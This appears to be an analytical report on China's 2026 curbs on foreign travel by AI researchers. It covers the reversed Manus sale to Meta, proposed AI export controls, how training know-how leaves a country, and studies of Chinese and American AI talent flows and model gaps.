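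In June, the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. About a week later, The Information reported that three early investors, Tencent and the investment firms HSG and ZhenFund, were joining the buyback. Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026).

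Under the plan reported by August, Manus would stay in Singapore, and its early investors and management would buy it at a valuation of about $2 billion, roughly what Meta had paid. Tencent would hold only a minority stake. This account comes from Hoje Macau's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), a Portuguese-language summary of Financial Times reports. On August 11, Manus told users that it would delete some of the data created since the sale and gave affected users until August 23 to copy it.

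According to the same summary, Beijing planned to lift the founders' travel restrictions, and Xiao had told staff he expected to return to Singapore soon. Regulators had also assured Manus that its operations would not suffer once it separated from Meta, according to a Hong Kong report, 信報's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*. Officials therefore seem to have made the founders' freedom to travel depend on ending the Meta deal, although they never said so publicly.

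Manus announced on September 1 that it was independent again and that the founding team would continue to lead it. It released a new version of its agent on September 28 and announced a partnership with the phone maker OPPO in October. Neither the September announcement nor any news report seems to confirm that Xiao and Ji have left China. They may well have left quietly, since the condition for lifting the restrictions had apparently been met, but the public evidence shows only a plan for them to leave. Manus has not published a new headcount or said how many of its staff work in Singapore.

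The order reversed the sale, which kept an American company from owning the engineers' work, but it did not require the engineers who had left China in 2025 to return. It required the parties to restore the situation that existed before the investment, when Manus was already in Singapore.

### How the case differs from the approval rule

The approval rule that Bloomberg reported in May applies earlier, before people leave, and covers people under no suspicion. Officials stopped Xiao and Ji because they were investigating a particular sale, while a researcher at Alibaba can be on the list without having sold anything or met a foreign buyer.

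| | Manus founders | People on the AI list |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | A review of one sale | Importance of their AI work |
| Where they lived | Singapore | Mostly China, as far as is known |
| Foreign travel | Reportedly none during the review | Possible with permission |
| End of the restriction | Reportedly planned once Manus separated from Meta | No known end |

The restriction on the founders was harsher while it lasted, but Xiao could expect it to end when the deal was cancelled or the investigation closed. A listed researcher has no such event to wait for and may have to ask permission before every trip for years.

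Bloomberg's reporting does not establish that the rule was a response to Manus, though its first report came only a month after the cancellation order. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), a reprint of the September report, dates the first restrictions on AI staff only to "earlier in 2026", which could mean before the order or even before the March meeting. Officials were also discouraging trips to the United States in early 2025, before Manus left China. The case may have made them more determined to control travel, but they already had reasons to do so.

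The Next Web calls Manus the direct origin of a separate new policy that would require Chinese technology companies to get government approval before accepting American capital. Reuters had not been able to verify that policy.

Even if the approval rule had existed in 2025, it might not have kept Manus in China. Officials would have had to put its founders on the list within weeks of the product's release, and if they did approve the company's move, they would presumably have approved the trips as well. The rule would have been more useful if they had hesitated, because they could have let the company open an office in Singapore while refusing to let Ji or a few key engineers work there.

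### What the case taught companies that want to move

Chinese companies had used Singapore for years to reach foreign customers and investors. Some also used a Singaporean address to try to look less Chinese, a practice critics call "Singapore-washing". Mohan Belani, a technology entrepreneur in Singapore, told Semafor that people had assumed such companies no longer had to follow China's requirements, and that Manus had made it "very clear that that's not the case".

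Lawyers drew much the same conclusion. Morgan Lewis advises investors to find out where a company's engineers developed its technology and how it left China, since the company's current address may not protect the deal. Zhou tells founders to consider where key staff can travel, as well as who will own the company, before they plan a sale. These firms earn money by advising on such risks, so they have a reason to stress them, but the order supports their main point.

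American rules make the problem harder, because a founder may not be able to satisfy both governments. Morgan Lewis describes investors who require startups to close their Chinese companies, move key staff abroad and stop serving Chinese customers. These steps make the startup more acceptable in Washington, but Chinese officials may see them as a plan to take technology out of the country. If Beijing then intervenes, American officials can argue that the company is still under Chinese control.

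O'Melveny suggests that companies consider approaching the NDRC before a foreign buyer takes over important Chinese technology. The ordinary stages of a review add up to 105 working days, or about five months, and officials can extend the last stage. Many buyers would not want to wait that long, and asking also draws officials' attention to a sale they might otherwise have missed. Officials were never likely to miss the sale of Manus, which was famous and was selling to Meta.

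Some analysts think Manus was careless. Grace Shao, who writes about Chinese AI, told Semafor that a move to Singapore was "not really intended to be a last minute step". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called the sale to Meta "quite bold" and said anyone in the field would have known the risks. On this view, a company could still move if it built a real business abroad and did not sell to a large American company within months. Beijing apparently let Manus stay in Singapore once Meta was no longer involved, which offers some support for this view.

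Other companies were less confident. The Information reported that, after the order, Moonshot AI and StepFun, which develop language models, and DeepRoute.ai were considering dismantling their overseas holding structures. Doing so would make it easier to show Beijing that they were Chinese companies, but harder to raise American money.

Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, said in the Financial Times' *Will Chinese companies still move to Singapore after Manus crackdown?* that founders who want to avoid attention must leave China before they are "as visible or successful" as Manus was. The approval rule strengthens his argument, because a famous founder may now need permission to travel to Singapore.

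Leaving China early, however, doesn't help founders who go back when summoned, as Xiao and Ji did. A founder in Singapore summoned today would know what happened to them and might refuse, but refusing is much harder for someone whose parents or business partners are still in China.

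## How AI know-how leaves a country and what the curbs can stop

Some of the know-how that officials reportedly want to keep from the United States can leave China only when someone who has it travels. The rest can leave by email, through the sale of a company or in a published paper, even if the people who produced it stay in Hangzhou.

The table shows what officials achieve by refusing a listed person's trip, assuming the person obeys, and what can still happen if they approve it.

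| How know-how leaves | If officials refuse the trip | If officials approve the trip |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher takes a job abroad | Blocked for as long as they keep refusing | The researcher may not come back |
| A team relocates | Blocked for listed members; others can go | Listed members can go too |
| A foreign buyer acquires the company | Little effect; the parties can sign remotely | No effect |
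| A researcher talks to people at a conference abroad | No private meetings; a video talk is still possible | Depends on what the researcher says |
| A foreign government questions a traveller | Blocked | Possible |
| Someone sends files abroad | No effect | No effect |
| A company publishes papers or model weights | No effect | No effect |

Travel approval works best against a researcher who wants to join a foreign laboratory. She can interview and sign the contract from home, but she has to leave China to move abroad. Even a delay may be enough, because after two years of refusals her inside information would be outdated, though her new employer would still gain an experienced engineer. But officials have to guess which trips are one-way. If a researcher with permission for a five-day conference plans to emigrate, they may not find out until she fails to return.

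Moving a whole team is harder, because several listed people would need permission at about the same time and officials could easily notice the pattern. A company could instead send engineers who aren't on the list and have them work remotely with the listed staff. In a note on China's new investment rules, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, advise AI companies to check whether their overseas teams can access systems, model parameters or research environments in China.

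A company can change hands without anyone travelling. The founders of Manus, for example, were already living in Singapore when they sold it.

At a conference, the conversations after a talk are riskier than the talk itself, because the speaker's company has usually approved the slides and often published the paper. A researcher might mention over dinner that her team spent three months on a popular idea and got nothing from it, which could save a competitor a great deal of computing time. Officials can prevent that conversation by refusing the trip, but she could still tell a foreign visitor in Shanghai the same thing.

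Refusing a researcher permission to travel also keeps her away from foreign police and border officers. Although she is unlikely to welcome a refusal that loses her a job, she may welcome this protection. That may be one reason officials thought advice was enough in 2025.

Travel approval doesn't stop anyone from sending files. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to 荣智慧 (2026), a writer for the Chinese magazine 南风窗. At one byte per parameter, an unreleased model of that size would be 1.6 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Its training code would be far smaller. An employee could steal either by uploading it from the office, so the company's network security matters much more than border checks.

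### What the files leave out

Files record only part of how a company builds a model. Some of the rest is tacit knowledge, which engineers learn through experience and may find hard to put into words.

Suppose a company is training a language model on several thousand chips in a two-month run. After each batch of text, the software calculates the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted that text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The loss falls for four weeks, then jumps.

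A jump in the loss could come from a batch of corrupted text, adjustments that are too large for this stage of training, rounding errors, or a single chip that produces wrong numbers without reporting a fault. The engineers can wait to see whether the loss recovers, go back to a copy of the model saved the day before and skip the suspicious text, or stop the run and look for a bug. They may waste days of work by thousands of chips if they wait too long, but they will never finish if they stop for every small jump.

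An engineer who has seen twenty such jumps may recognise this one from the shape of the curve and remember that a similar one went away within an hour. She could write down what she did, and a good company would ask her to, but her note would probably record only that the team went back to Tuesday's copy and skipped 300 batches. A reader wouldn't learn from it how to tell a harmless jump from a dangerous one.

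Even a detailed paper leaves much of this out. DeepSeek's 2024 technical report on V3, the model from which it developed R1, describes the design and many of the training settings. It says the team never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model during training, and that the widely quoted cost estimate excludes earlier research and experiments. A competitor can copy the settings that worked, but the report contains much less about which alternatives DeepSeek rejected and why.

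Companies can publish some of this too. DeepSeek's first paper on R1 described two approaches that had failed, so anyone could learn about them without hiring the company's staff. Tacit knowledge may also appear in textbooks within a few years.

People are harder to replace than documents mainly because the next problem will be different. If the next model is four times as large, the old notes may not cover whatever goes wrong, but the engineer who wrote them can look at the new training curve and suggest what to check. Someone else could learn to do this only by working on large training runs, which few companies can afford. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), the social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, cites industry estimates that training a top model often takes tens of thousands of AI chips. A departing engineer's experience is therefore most valuable to a company that already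 has the chips, which helps explain why Chinese officials worry so much about American companies.

However, no single engineer knows everything about a large model. One person may understand the training data and another the software that connects the chips. Someone who leaves alone also loses her colleagues, the code and the records of past experiments. She may warn her new employer on her first day about approaches that failed, but rebuilding a way of working that depended on thirty other people could take her many months. A company that moves abroad with its core team keeps much more. The list is poorly suited to keeping this shared knowledge in China because officials assess individuals. They could restrict a laboratory's five most famous researchers and still lose most of its know-how if twenty lesser-known colleagues moved to Singapore.

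### Guarded staff and open weights

DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download many of their models, so an American competitor apparently doesn't need to poach an engineer to get the technology. That makes it seem odd for officials to guard the companies' staff.

A model's weights do not reveal how it was trained. Someone who downloads them can run the model, adapt it and examine its structure, including the number and size of its layers. But the weights do not show which texts the model learned from, the order in which it saw them or the experiments that came before. A competitor can use the current model but would still have to work out much of the training method to build a better one. DeepSeek's staff also know about models that the company has not released. Alibaba has closed models as well as open ones, so some of its researchers work on technology that it may never publish.

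A company also chooses what to publish and when. It can release a model to attract users once the next one is well under way, and keep the most useful details of how it was trained secret. But it cannot choose what an engineer tells her next employer. Chinese officials can therefore encourage open releases and still worry about departures without contradicting themselves.

One argument against the controls is that the companies have already given so much away. A foreign firm can download a capable model today and use its answers to train another. DeepSeek's papers explain many of its methods. If DeepSeek publishes a new model every few months with a long technical report, its staff covered by the rule may be only a few months ahead of what outsiders can read. Travel approval would then protect a short lead while placing a considerable burden on the people concerned.

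American laboratories may not have much to learn from these engineers anyway. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites an October Reuters report that US restrictions on chip exports had so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead. A leading laboratory would probably be most interested in how Chinese teams get good results from fewer or weaker chips, which is valuable knowledge but also the subject DeepSeek has written about most openly.

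Travel controls do almost nothing to protect models that companies have already released. They can protect unpublished methods for a while, and they can keep skilled people available to build the next model in China. Keeping those people available is probably more important, because an engineer's judgement stays useful longer than any particular secret. It would help China even if she knew nothing confidential, so "preventing leaks" seems too narrow a description of what travel approval does.

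### The rules on moving staff and companies abroad

In 2026 the Chinese government also introduced or discussed controls on companies, which cover some of the routes travel approval leaves open. The first to take effect, on July 1, was Order 837, the outbound investment regulation. 荣智慧 describes it as controlling the "flesh and equity" (肉身与股权) of Chinese AI companies, meaning where their people go and who owns them.

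Its Article 13 treats staff postings, remote guidance and training as ways of transferring technology. Xie and colleagues say this covers most of the disguised exports common in foreign investments, and they take it as a sign that regulators know these practices well. According to Reed Smith (2026), another law firm, the earlier investment rules did not cover such transfers. Zhong Lun's *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* adds that Article 13 applies to licences, technical services and technology that a company contributes in return for shares.

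A startup that wants to repeat Manus's move to Singapore would therefore have to consider what its engineers know as well as where it is registered. It might also face a security review, which Article 15 requires for investments that may affect national security. Officials have yet to define the review's exact scope. Companies that break the approval rules or don't cooperate with a review risk a fine of up to 10% of the investment and a ban on further foreign investment for one to three years. Executives and others directly responsible can be fined up to 100,000 yuan each. An order to dispose of the foreign shares would be a much greater threat than the personal fine to a founder about to sell a company for $2 billion.

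The regulation has two large gaps. First, it applies to investors, including individual investors living in China, but not to a researcher who leaves Alibaba for a salaried job in California. Second, Article 13 covers only technology whose export the state already bans or restricts. The list of such technology had no specific entry for language models or AI agents, so it was unclear how much of an AI engineer's knowledge the article covered.

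According to Yuyuan Tantian, officials had already begun preparing a revision with new entries in the first half of 2026, around the time that agencies started telling AI staff to ask before they travelled. By July, the commerce ministry had also spent the previous month discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. The limits might have covered both open and closed models, as well as unreleased ones.

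One of the sources said officials had also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. Such a rule would apply to an employee who emailed training code abroad as well as to one who carried it through an airport. Sources in the same report said China had investigated whether Manus and other startups that moved abroad had broken export control laws.

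Reuters could not establish how the limits on models would work or whether they would ever take effect. Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that regulators were still consulting AI and chip companies, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). The strictest public proposal came in May from a panel of Chinese legal experts, who suggested requiring developers to keep the most sensitive models unreleased or restrict them to use within China. If the government had adopted that idea, the apparent contradiction between releasing model weights openly and restricting staff travel would have largely disappeared.

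### The October proposal

On October 16 the commerce and science ministries took a milder approach and proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of export bans and restrictions. The proposed revision also covers biomedicine and solar power. Companies may not export a banned technology and need a licence for a restricted one, as the commerce ministry explained when it last changed the catalogue in July 2025. They can export any other technology freely once they register the contract.

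The proposed bans cover models trained on what the state classifies as "core data", and advanced agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. The technology behind other large models would need a licence if the model took 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed the parameter threshold, according to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026). The proposed restrictions also cover some chip design technologies.

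How the curbs apply to a model depends on how the company offers it abroad. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through a website, an app or an API, which lets other programs send it questions. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and with online access the customer receives only answers. The company would need a licence to install the model on a customer's own servers in Dubai, but could get one automatically if it used its own cloud servers there.

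Technology that is already public, through an open release or an academic paper, would fall outside the controls. 荣智慧 expects this to exempt DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is below the size threshold but ranks among the top ten. Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 would not qualify for the exemption. Companies could get automatic licences for new open releases. The exemption applies only to what a company has published, so releasing a model's weights would presumably not exempt an unpublished training method. On this reading, the proposal, like the travel rule, distinguishes between a model that anyone can download and the knowledge of how to make it.

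The public could comment until November 15. By early December the ministries did not appear to have adopted the revised catalogue, and they could still change it. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies from October 16 until the revision takes effect, according to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026). The requirement also covers exports that were already under way.

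DeepSeek and MiniMax completed this registration within a week. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes Yuyuan Tantian as saying that they had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The Chinese post says that the two companies completed the formalities and went ahead with open release and overseas licensing, and does not mention a grant of rights. The ministries' announcement requires companies to register before they export but doesn't say that they must wait for permission. The temporary system therefore resembles trip reporting more than travel approval. DeepSeek's researchers may currently need approval to travel abroad, while the company may only need to register before releasing a model there.

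### Whether a person can be an export

The commerce ministry's October announcement (商务部, 2026) lists the exports that companies must register as the sale of technology to a foreign party, a licence to use it abroad and a change that puts its owner under foreign control. It does not name travel, recruitment or training, though the ministry can add other cases by notice. An engineer who resigns and moves to San Francisco does none of the things listed, even if she knows every detail of a restricted technology.

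The AI announcement refers only to "technology export operators" and does not define them. The ministry was more explicit in its announcement of controls on rare earth technology (商务部, 2025), which defined exporters to include Chinese citizens as well as companies.

Still, officials seem to think that people can export technology by explaining it. The activities that would qualify for automatic licences include joint research using foreign resources and work on international standards, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). In both, engineers transfer much of the technology by talking to foreign colleagues. The ministry would have no reason to offer automatic licences for these activities if it thought they could never involve an export.

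If the revised catalogue takes effect, it could also make exit bans easier to justify under Article 4 of Order 841, which requires a breach of export control or similar rules. It may be hard at present to show that an engineer broke such a rule by describing a training method to a foreign company, but it would be easier if the method were in the catalogue and she had no licence. A researcher who has disclosed nothing and wants to work abroad would still not be in breach. The only reported 2026 measure aimed at such researchers is the unpublished requirement to seek approval before travelling.

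## The competition between China and the United States for AI researchers

No study seems to count how many researchers leave Chinese AI companies for American ones each year, although that is the kind of move a travel approval rule is best suited to stopping. The available studies mostly record where people took their first degree and where they work now. By that measure, most leading researchers who studied in China now work there, and the share who do was growing well before the approval rule.

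### Where researchers trained and where they work

The largest recent count is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published on September 23, 2026. They studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, which accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025. With the help of AI tools, they traced the education and workplaces of about 40% of these researchers (10,280, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a summary of Ma's Washington Post article). Ma and Yang treated anyone with an undergraduate degree from a Chinese university as being of Chinese origin. Their 2022 figures come from an earlier edition with a much smaller random sample.

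| NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Have a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Work in China, among those with a first degree from China | 57% | 69% |

China's share of the workforce grew because Chinese universities had taught more of the authors and more of those authors were working in China. The 69% includes both people who never left and people who came back, so it doesn't show how much each group contributed.

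American institutions nevertheless came to depend more on Chinese graduates. Among authors working in the United States, 38% had a first degree from China in 2022, according to a Paulson Institute study cited by the technology site KrASIA. That share rose by four percentage points, so it was probably about 42% in 2025.

Ma and Yang also report that in 2025 the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures are almost certainly the difference between where people studied and where they now work, not migration during that year. About 3,500 people in the sample worked in the United States and about 1,340 had first degrees from there, a difference of roughly 2,160. Some of those people may have moved twenty years ago.

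*In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Straits Times, says that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States, only one person in China "made the opposite journey", meaning someone with an American first degree who works in China. The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022. It doesn't measure how many Chinese researchers return home, because a Tsinghua graduate who takes a doctorate in Pittsburgh and then goes back to China isn't counted on either side.

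Authors at a single conference are an imperfect sample of the people officials might put on the list. Engineers who keep a large training run going may never write a paper for NeurIPS, and American laboratories publish little about their best models, so their staff may be underrepresented. NeurIPS also accepted about four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so its authors are now a less exclusive group.

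The Economist analysed the same conference and got similar results. It found that half of the researchers in 2025 had started out in China, up from 29% in 2019, and that nearly 70% of those with Chinese first degrees had stayed there, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The agreement makes a simple counting error by Ma and Yang less likely, but it can't show whether NeurIPS authors are typical of the field.

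Counts of all AI researchers vary too much to show which country is ahead. 凤凰网 cites the research company Digital Science's count of 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, puts the number of leading AI authors and inventors in the United States at 220,520, almost 16 times Digital Science's US figure. The two counts evidently use very different definitions of a researcher.

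### Who stays in the United States

Following individuals is a better way to find out whether researchers go back to China. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) did this for the Carnegie Endowment in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, revisiting a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. In 2019, 100 of them had a first degree from China and were studying or working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten worked for Chinese companies or universities, and three were at institutions in other countries. Of the 87 who stayed, six were still doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, and the rest were split almost evenly between companies and professorships.

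Because the sample has only 100 people, the true share who went to Chinese institutions could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%, even if the sample is representative. Sheehan and Zhuang classified institutions by their headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would count as working at an American one. And because everyone in the sample was already at an American institution in 2019, the result doesn't measure how many younger researchers decided not to go to one.

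The Economist found more returns in a different group, Chinese NeurIPS researchers with graduate degrees from abroad. In 2019, 12% of them had gone back to China, and by 2025, 28% had. The two findings are compatible because The Economist's group includes recent graduates, who have fewer ties to the country where they studied, and people who studied outside the United States.

Returns also rose across the sciences. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports on a Stanford study of 1.2 million scholars. The study counted 31 ethnically Chinese scientists moving from institutions abroad to China in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. The count ends in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and doesn't separate AI researchers from other scientists.

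Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), an online summary of the AI Index, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. But the underlying chart seems to show net inflow, the number of arrivals minus the number of departures, which fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The decimals all work out as twelfths, so these are probably monthly averages, which would mean a net gain of roughly 3,900 people in 2022 and 310 in 2025. Fewer arrivals, more departures or both could explain the fall.

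These figures can't show what is happening between China and the United States because Zeki, the company that supplied the data, covers only talent outside China. This gap also undermines the summary's statement that the United States has more AI talent than any other country.

### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

Studies of DeepSeek's researchers look at a group closer to the people the approval rule covers. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), published by Stanford's Hoover Institution, examined the 223 researchers named on the company's first five papers. Of the 201 whose backgrounds could be established, 171 were at Chinese institutions and 15 at American ones. About a quarter had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and 63% of that group had spent just one year in the United States.

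In June 2026, the Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with traceable affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions, down from 55.2% a year earlier.

Eighty DeepSeek authors have had an American affiliation, and they are the most cited group. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven DeepSeek papers, only ten have purely Chinese careers on record. DeepSeek therefore doesn't support the popular view that China's best AI comes from people who never left the country, although Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes its team as "entirely educated in China".

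Johnston and Zegart also report that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Their study starts with people who contributed to DeepSeek's papers, so this figure is not a return rate for Chinese researchers in general. A Peking University graduate who went to Stanford and stayed to work at Google would normally not appear in it. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people at American institutions and found that few had gone back. Much of the difference between 70% and 10% probably comes from how each study chose its researchers.

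### What attracts researchers to each country

American companies pay more. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American organisation, told Times Higher Education that pay packages in Silicon Valley are often two or three times those in China, although Chinese technology companies are catching up. Offers to the top researchers are far larger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive disputed that such offers were common.

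Many of the researchers American laboratories wanted came from China. According to 凤凰网, a leaked list showed that half of the original members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China, and The Economist found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. But Meta hired many of its new staff from other American laboratories, so its offers are weak evidence that American companies are recruiting in Hangzhou.

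China has become more attractive to AI researchers because it offers more interesting work. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that ten years ago, researchers had few chances to work at the front of the field in China. Now they can train a leading model without moving abroad or working in a second language. Ma calls the industry that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other companies have built "formidable", according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026).

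Early-career researchers who had moved back to China told The Economist that a strong job market, interesting work and being near their families outweighed the drawbacks, including long hours and fierce competition. Some still thought America was the better place for research. Another reason to leave, according to Lee, is the "bamboo ceiling", the barriers to promotion that many Asians face in the United States. She also says that returning academics face political and bureaucratic constraints and that some lose their foreign collaborators.

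Several well-known researchers have moved in each direction. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, earned his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and founded Moonshot in Beijing in 2023. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, according to KrASIA. He Kaiming moved from China to the United States. At Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, he helped invent the residual network, a way of building very deep neural networks that most later AI models use in some form. He is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and also works for Google DeepMind.

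None of these people went straight from a leading Chinese model developer to an American laboratory. Such moves may go unreported, particularly among junior staff, but the best-known cases provide little evidence of the departures the approval rule could prevent.

### American barriers

An Alibaba engineer on the list who wants to work in San Francisco needs permission from both China and the United States, which has made it harder for her to enter.

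The barriers began to rise in 2018, during Donald Trump's first term. Officials restricted student visas and discussed banning Chinese students, and applicants for visa renewals faced long delays. The Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, led to investigations of many academics of Chinese descent, and several of the resulting prosecutions collapsed. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. The department ended the initiative in 2022, but researchers' fear of being suspected probably lasted longer.

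A 2020 presidential proclamation bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States, mainly those with ties to institutions that the US government links to China's military. It still seems to be in force, since Ma called for its repeal in November 2026. Ma and Yang name tighter visa rules and the jobs available in China as likely reasons why more Chinese researchers stay there, but they can't separate the two effects with their data.

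The second Trump administration also made it more expensive to hire people from abroad. In September 2025 it set a $100,000 fee for new petitions for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, initially for one year. Officials later said that the fee did not generally apply to people already in the country who were changing their visa status. A laboratory could therefore avoid the fee if it hired a Chinese student who had just finished a doctorate at Stanford, but not if it hired an engineer living in Hangzhou. The fee is trivial for a company prepared to offer a researcher millions of dollars, though it may matter to a startup or a university.

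US policy on Chinese students has been erratic. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students who had Communist Party connections or were studying in critical fields. Three months later Trump said he would let in 600,000 Chinese students.

American officials support some of these restrictions for security reasons, including the worry that the United States is training researchers for its main rival. The finding that 87 of 100 stayed suggests that this worry was exaggerated for researchers who were established in the United States by 2019. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours a less confrontational foreign policy, argues that the restrictions weaken the American talent base more than they harm China. His argument is good for AI, because a researcher whom the United States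 turns away can now find comparable work in Beijing. Even so, The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reported that Chinese researchers continued to drive important work at American companies and universities through the first year of the immigration crackdown.

### How China recruits

The Chinese government has made recruiting leading scientists a national priority. Over the two years to October 2026, it introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous research grants, according to The Straits Times. The visa, called the K visa, has been available since October 2025 to young foreigners with science and technology backgrounds, who don't need a job offer to apply.

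A visa doesn't help most of the researchers whom Chinese companies have the best chance of attracting, because they are Chinese citizens and don't need one to return from the United States. It could help those who have become American citizens, because China doesn't recognise dual nationality and treats them as foreigners.

Employers therefore do much of the recruiting themselves. KrASIA reports that Chinese companies look for potential returnees at NeurIPS. Universities offer senior posts. Times Higher Education counted more than a dozen prominent Chinese scientists who left prestigious American jobs for China in the first eight months of 2026. One of them, Chen Ye, a specialist in semiconductor quality control with nearly two decades in the industry, became a distinguished professor at Zhejiang University. Yisu Zhou, a professor at Duke Kunshan University, told the magazine that the Chinese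 government's long-term commitment to funding offers stability that American science now lacks.

China has had much less success attracting AI researchers who have no earlier connection to the country. If the ratio of 30 to 1 is right, only about 50 people in Ma and Yang's sample of more than 10,000 have American undergraduate degrees and work in China.

### How close Chinese models are to American ones

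The best Chinese model that anyone can download was about three months behind the best publicly available American models in early December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap using an index that combines many tests. For each open model, he looked for the first day a closed model had reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on December 3, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

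The delay grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it was released in January 2025. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on December 3, almost twice as far behind as Kimi was that day.

Other measurements give a somewhat larger gap. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. A report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gave the same figure for Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. An older analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. The secret tests may be fairer, because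 developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen.

The ranking can also change within weeks. When Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro online on October 23, the model scored 55 on another index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and that other leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all scored 53. American companies then released stronger models. By December 4, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

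All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. His figures also cover only open Chinese models, so a better closed model from Alibaba or another company would narrow the gap.

Because Chinese models trail American ones by only three or four months, an engineer from Moonshot or DeepSeek could probably do useful work at an American laboratory almost immediately. The laboratory would already have a better model than Kimi, so it would be hiring her mainly for her ability rather than for her knowledge of how to build a model that good.

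### A scarce asset or a small outflow

Ma and Yang's percentages give rough estimates of how many researchers China could lose and how many it could win back. About 5,900 people in their sample had a first degree from China. About 4,000 of them worked in China and 1,800 worked elsewhere, probably about 1,500 of them in the United States. If the conference's other authors are similar, roughly 10,000 Chinese-trained authors worked in China in 2025 and about 4,500 worked abroad.

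Only a small fraction of those 10,000 are likely to be on the list. Many work at universities, where older travel rules may already apply to them, and most of the rest are probably not important enough to interest an agency. Fewer still would take a job in the United States. The group abroad is therefore much larger than the group the approval rule is likely to stop from leaving.

On these numbers, the rule appears to address a small outflow. The share of Chinese-trained authors working in China rose by 12 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, or about 1,750 people across the 2025 conference. Advice against trips to the United States and the holding of passports at DeepSeek began only near the end of that period and affected few people, so they can't explain much of the rise. Better jobs and American visa policy are more likely causes, and their effects would have continued without travel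 approval.

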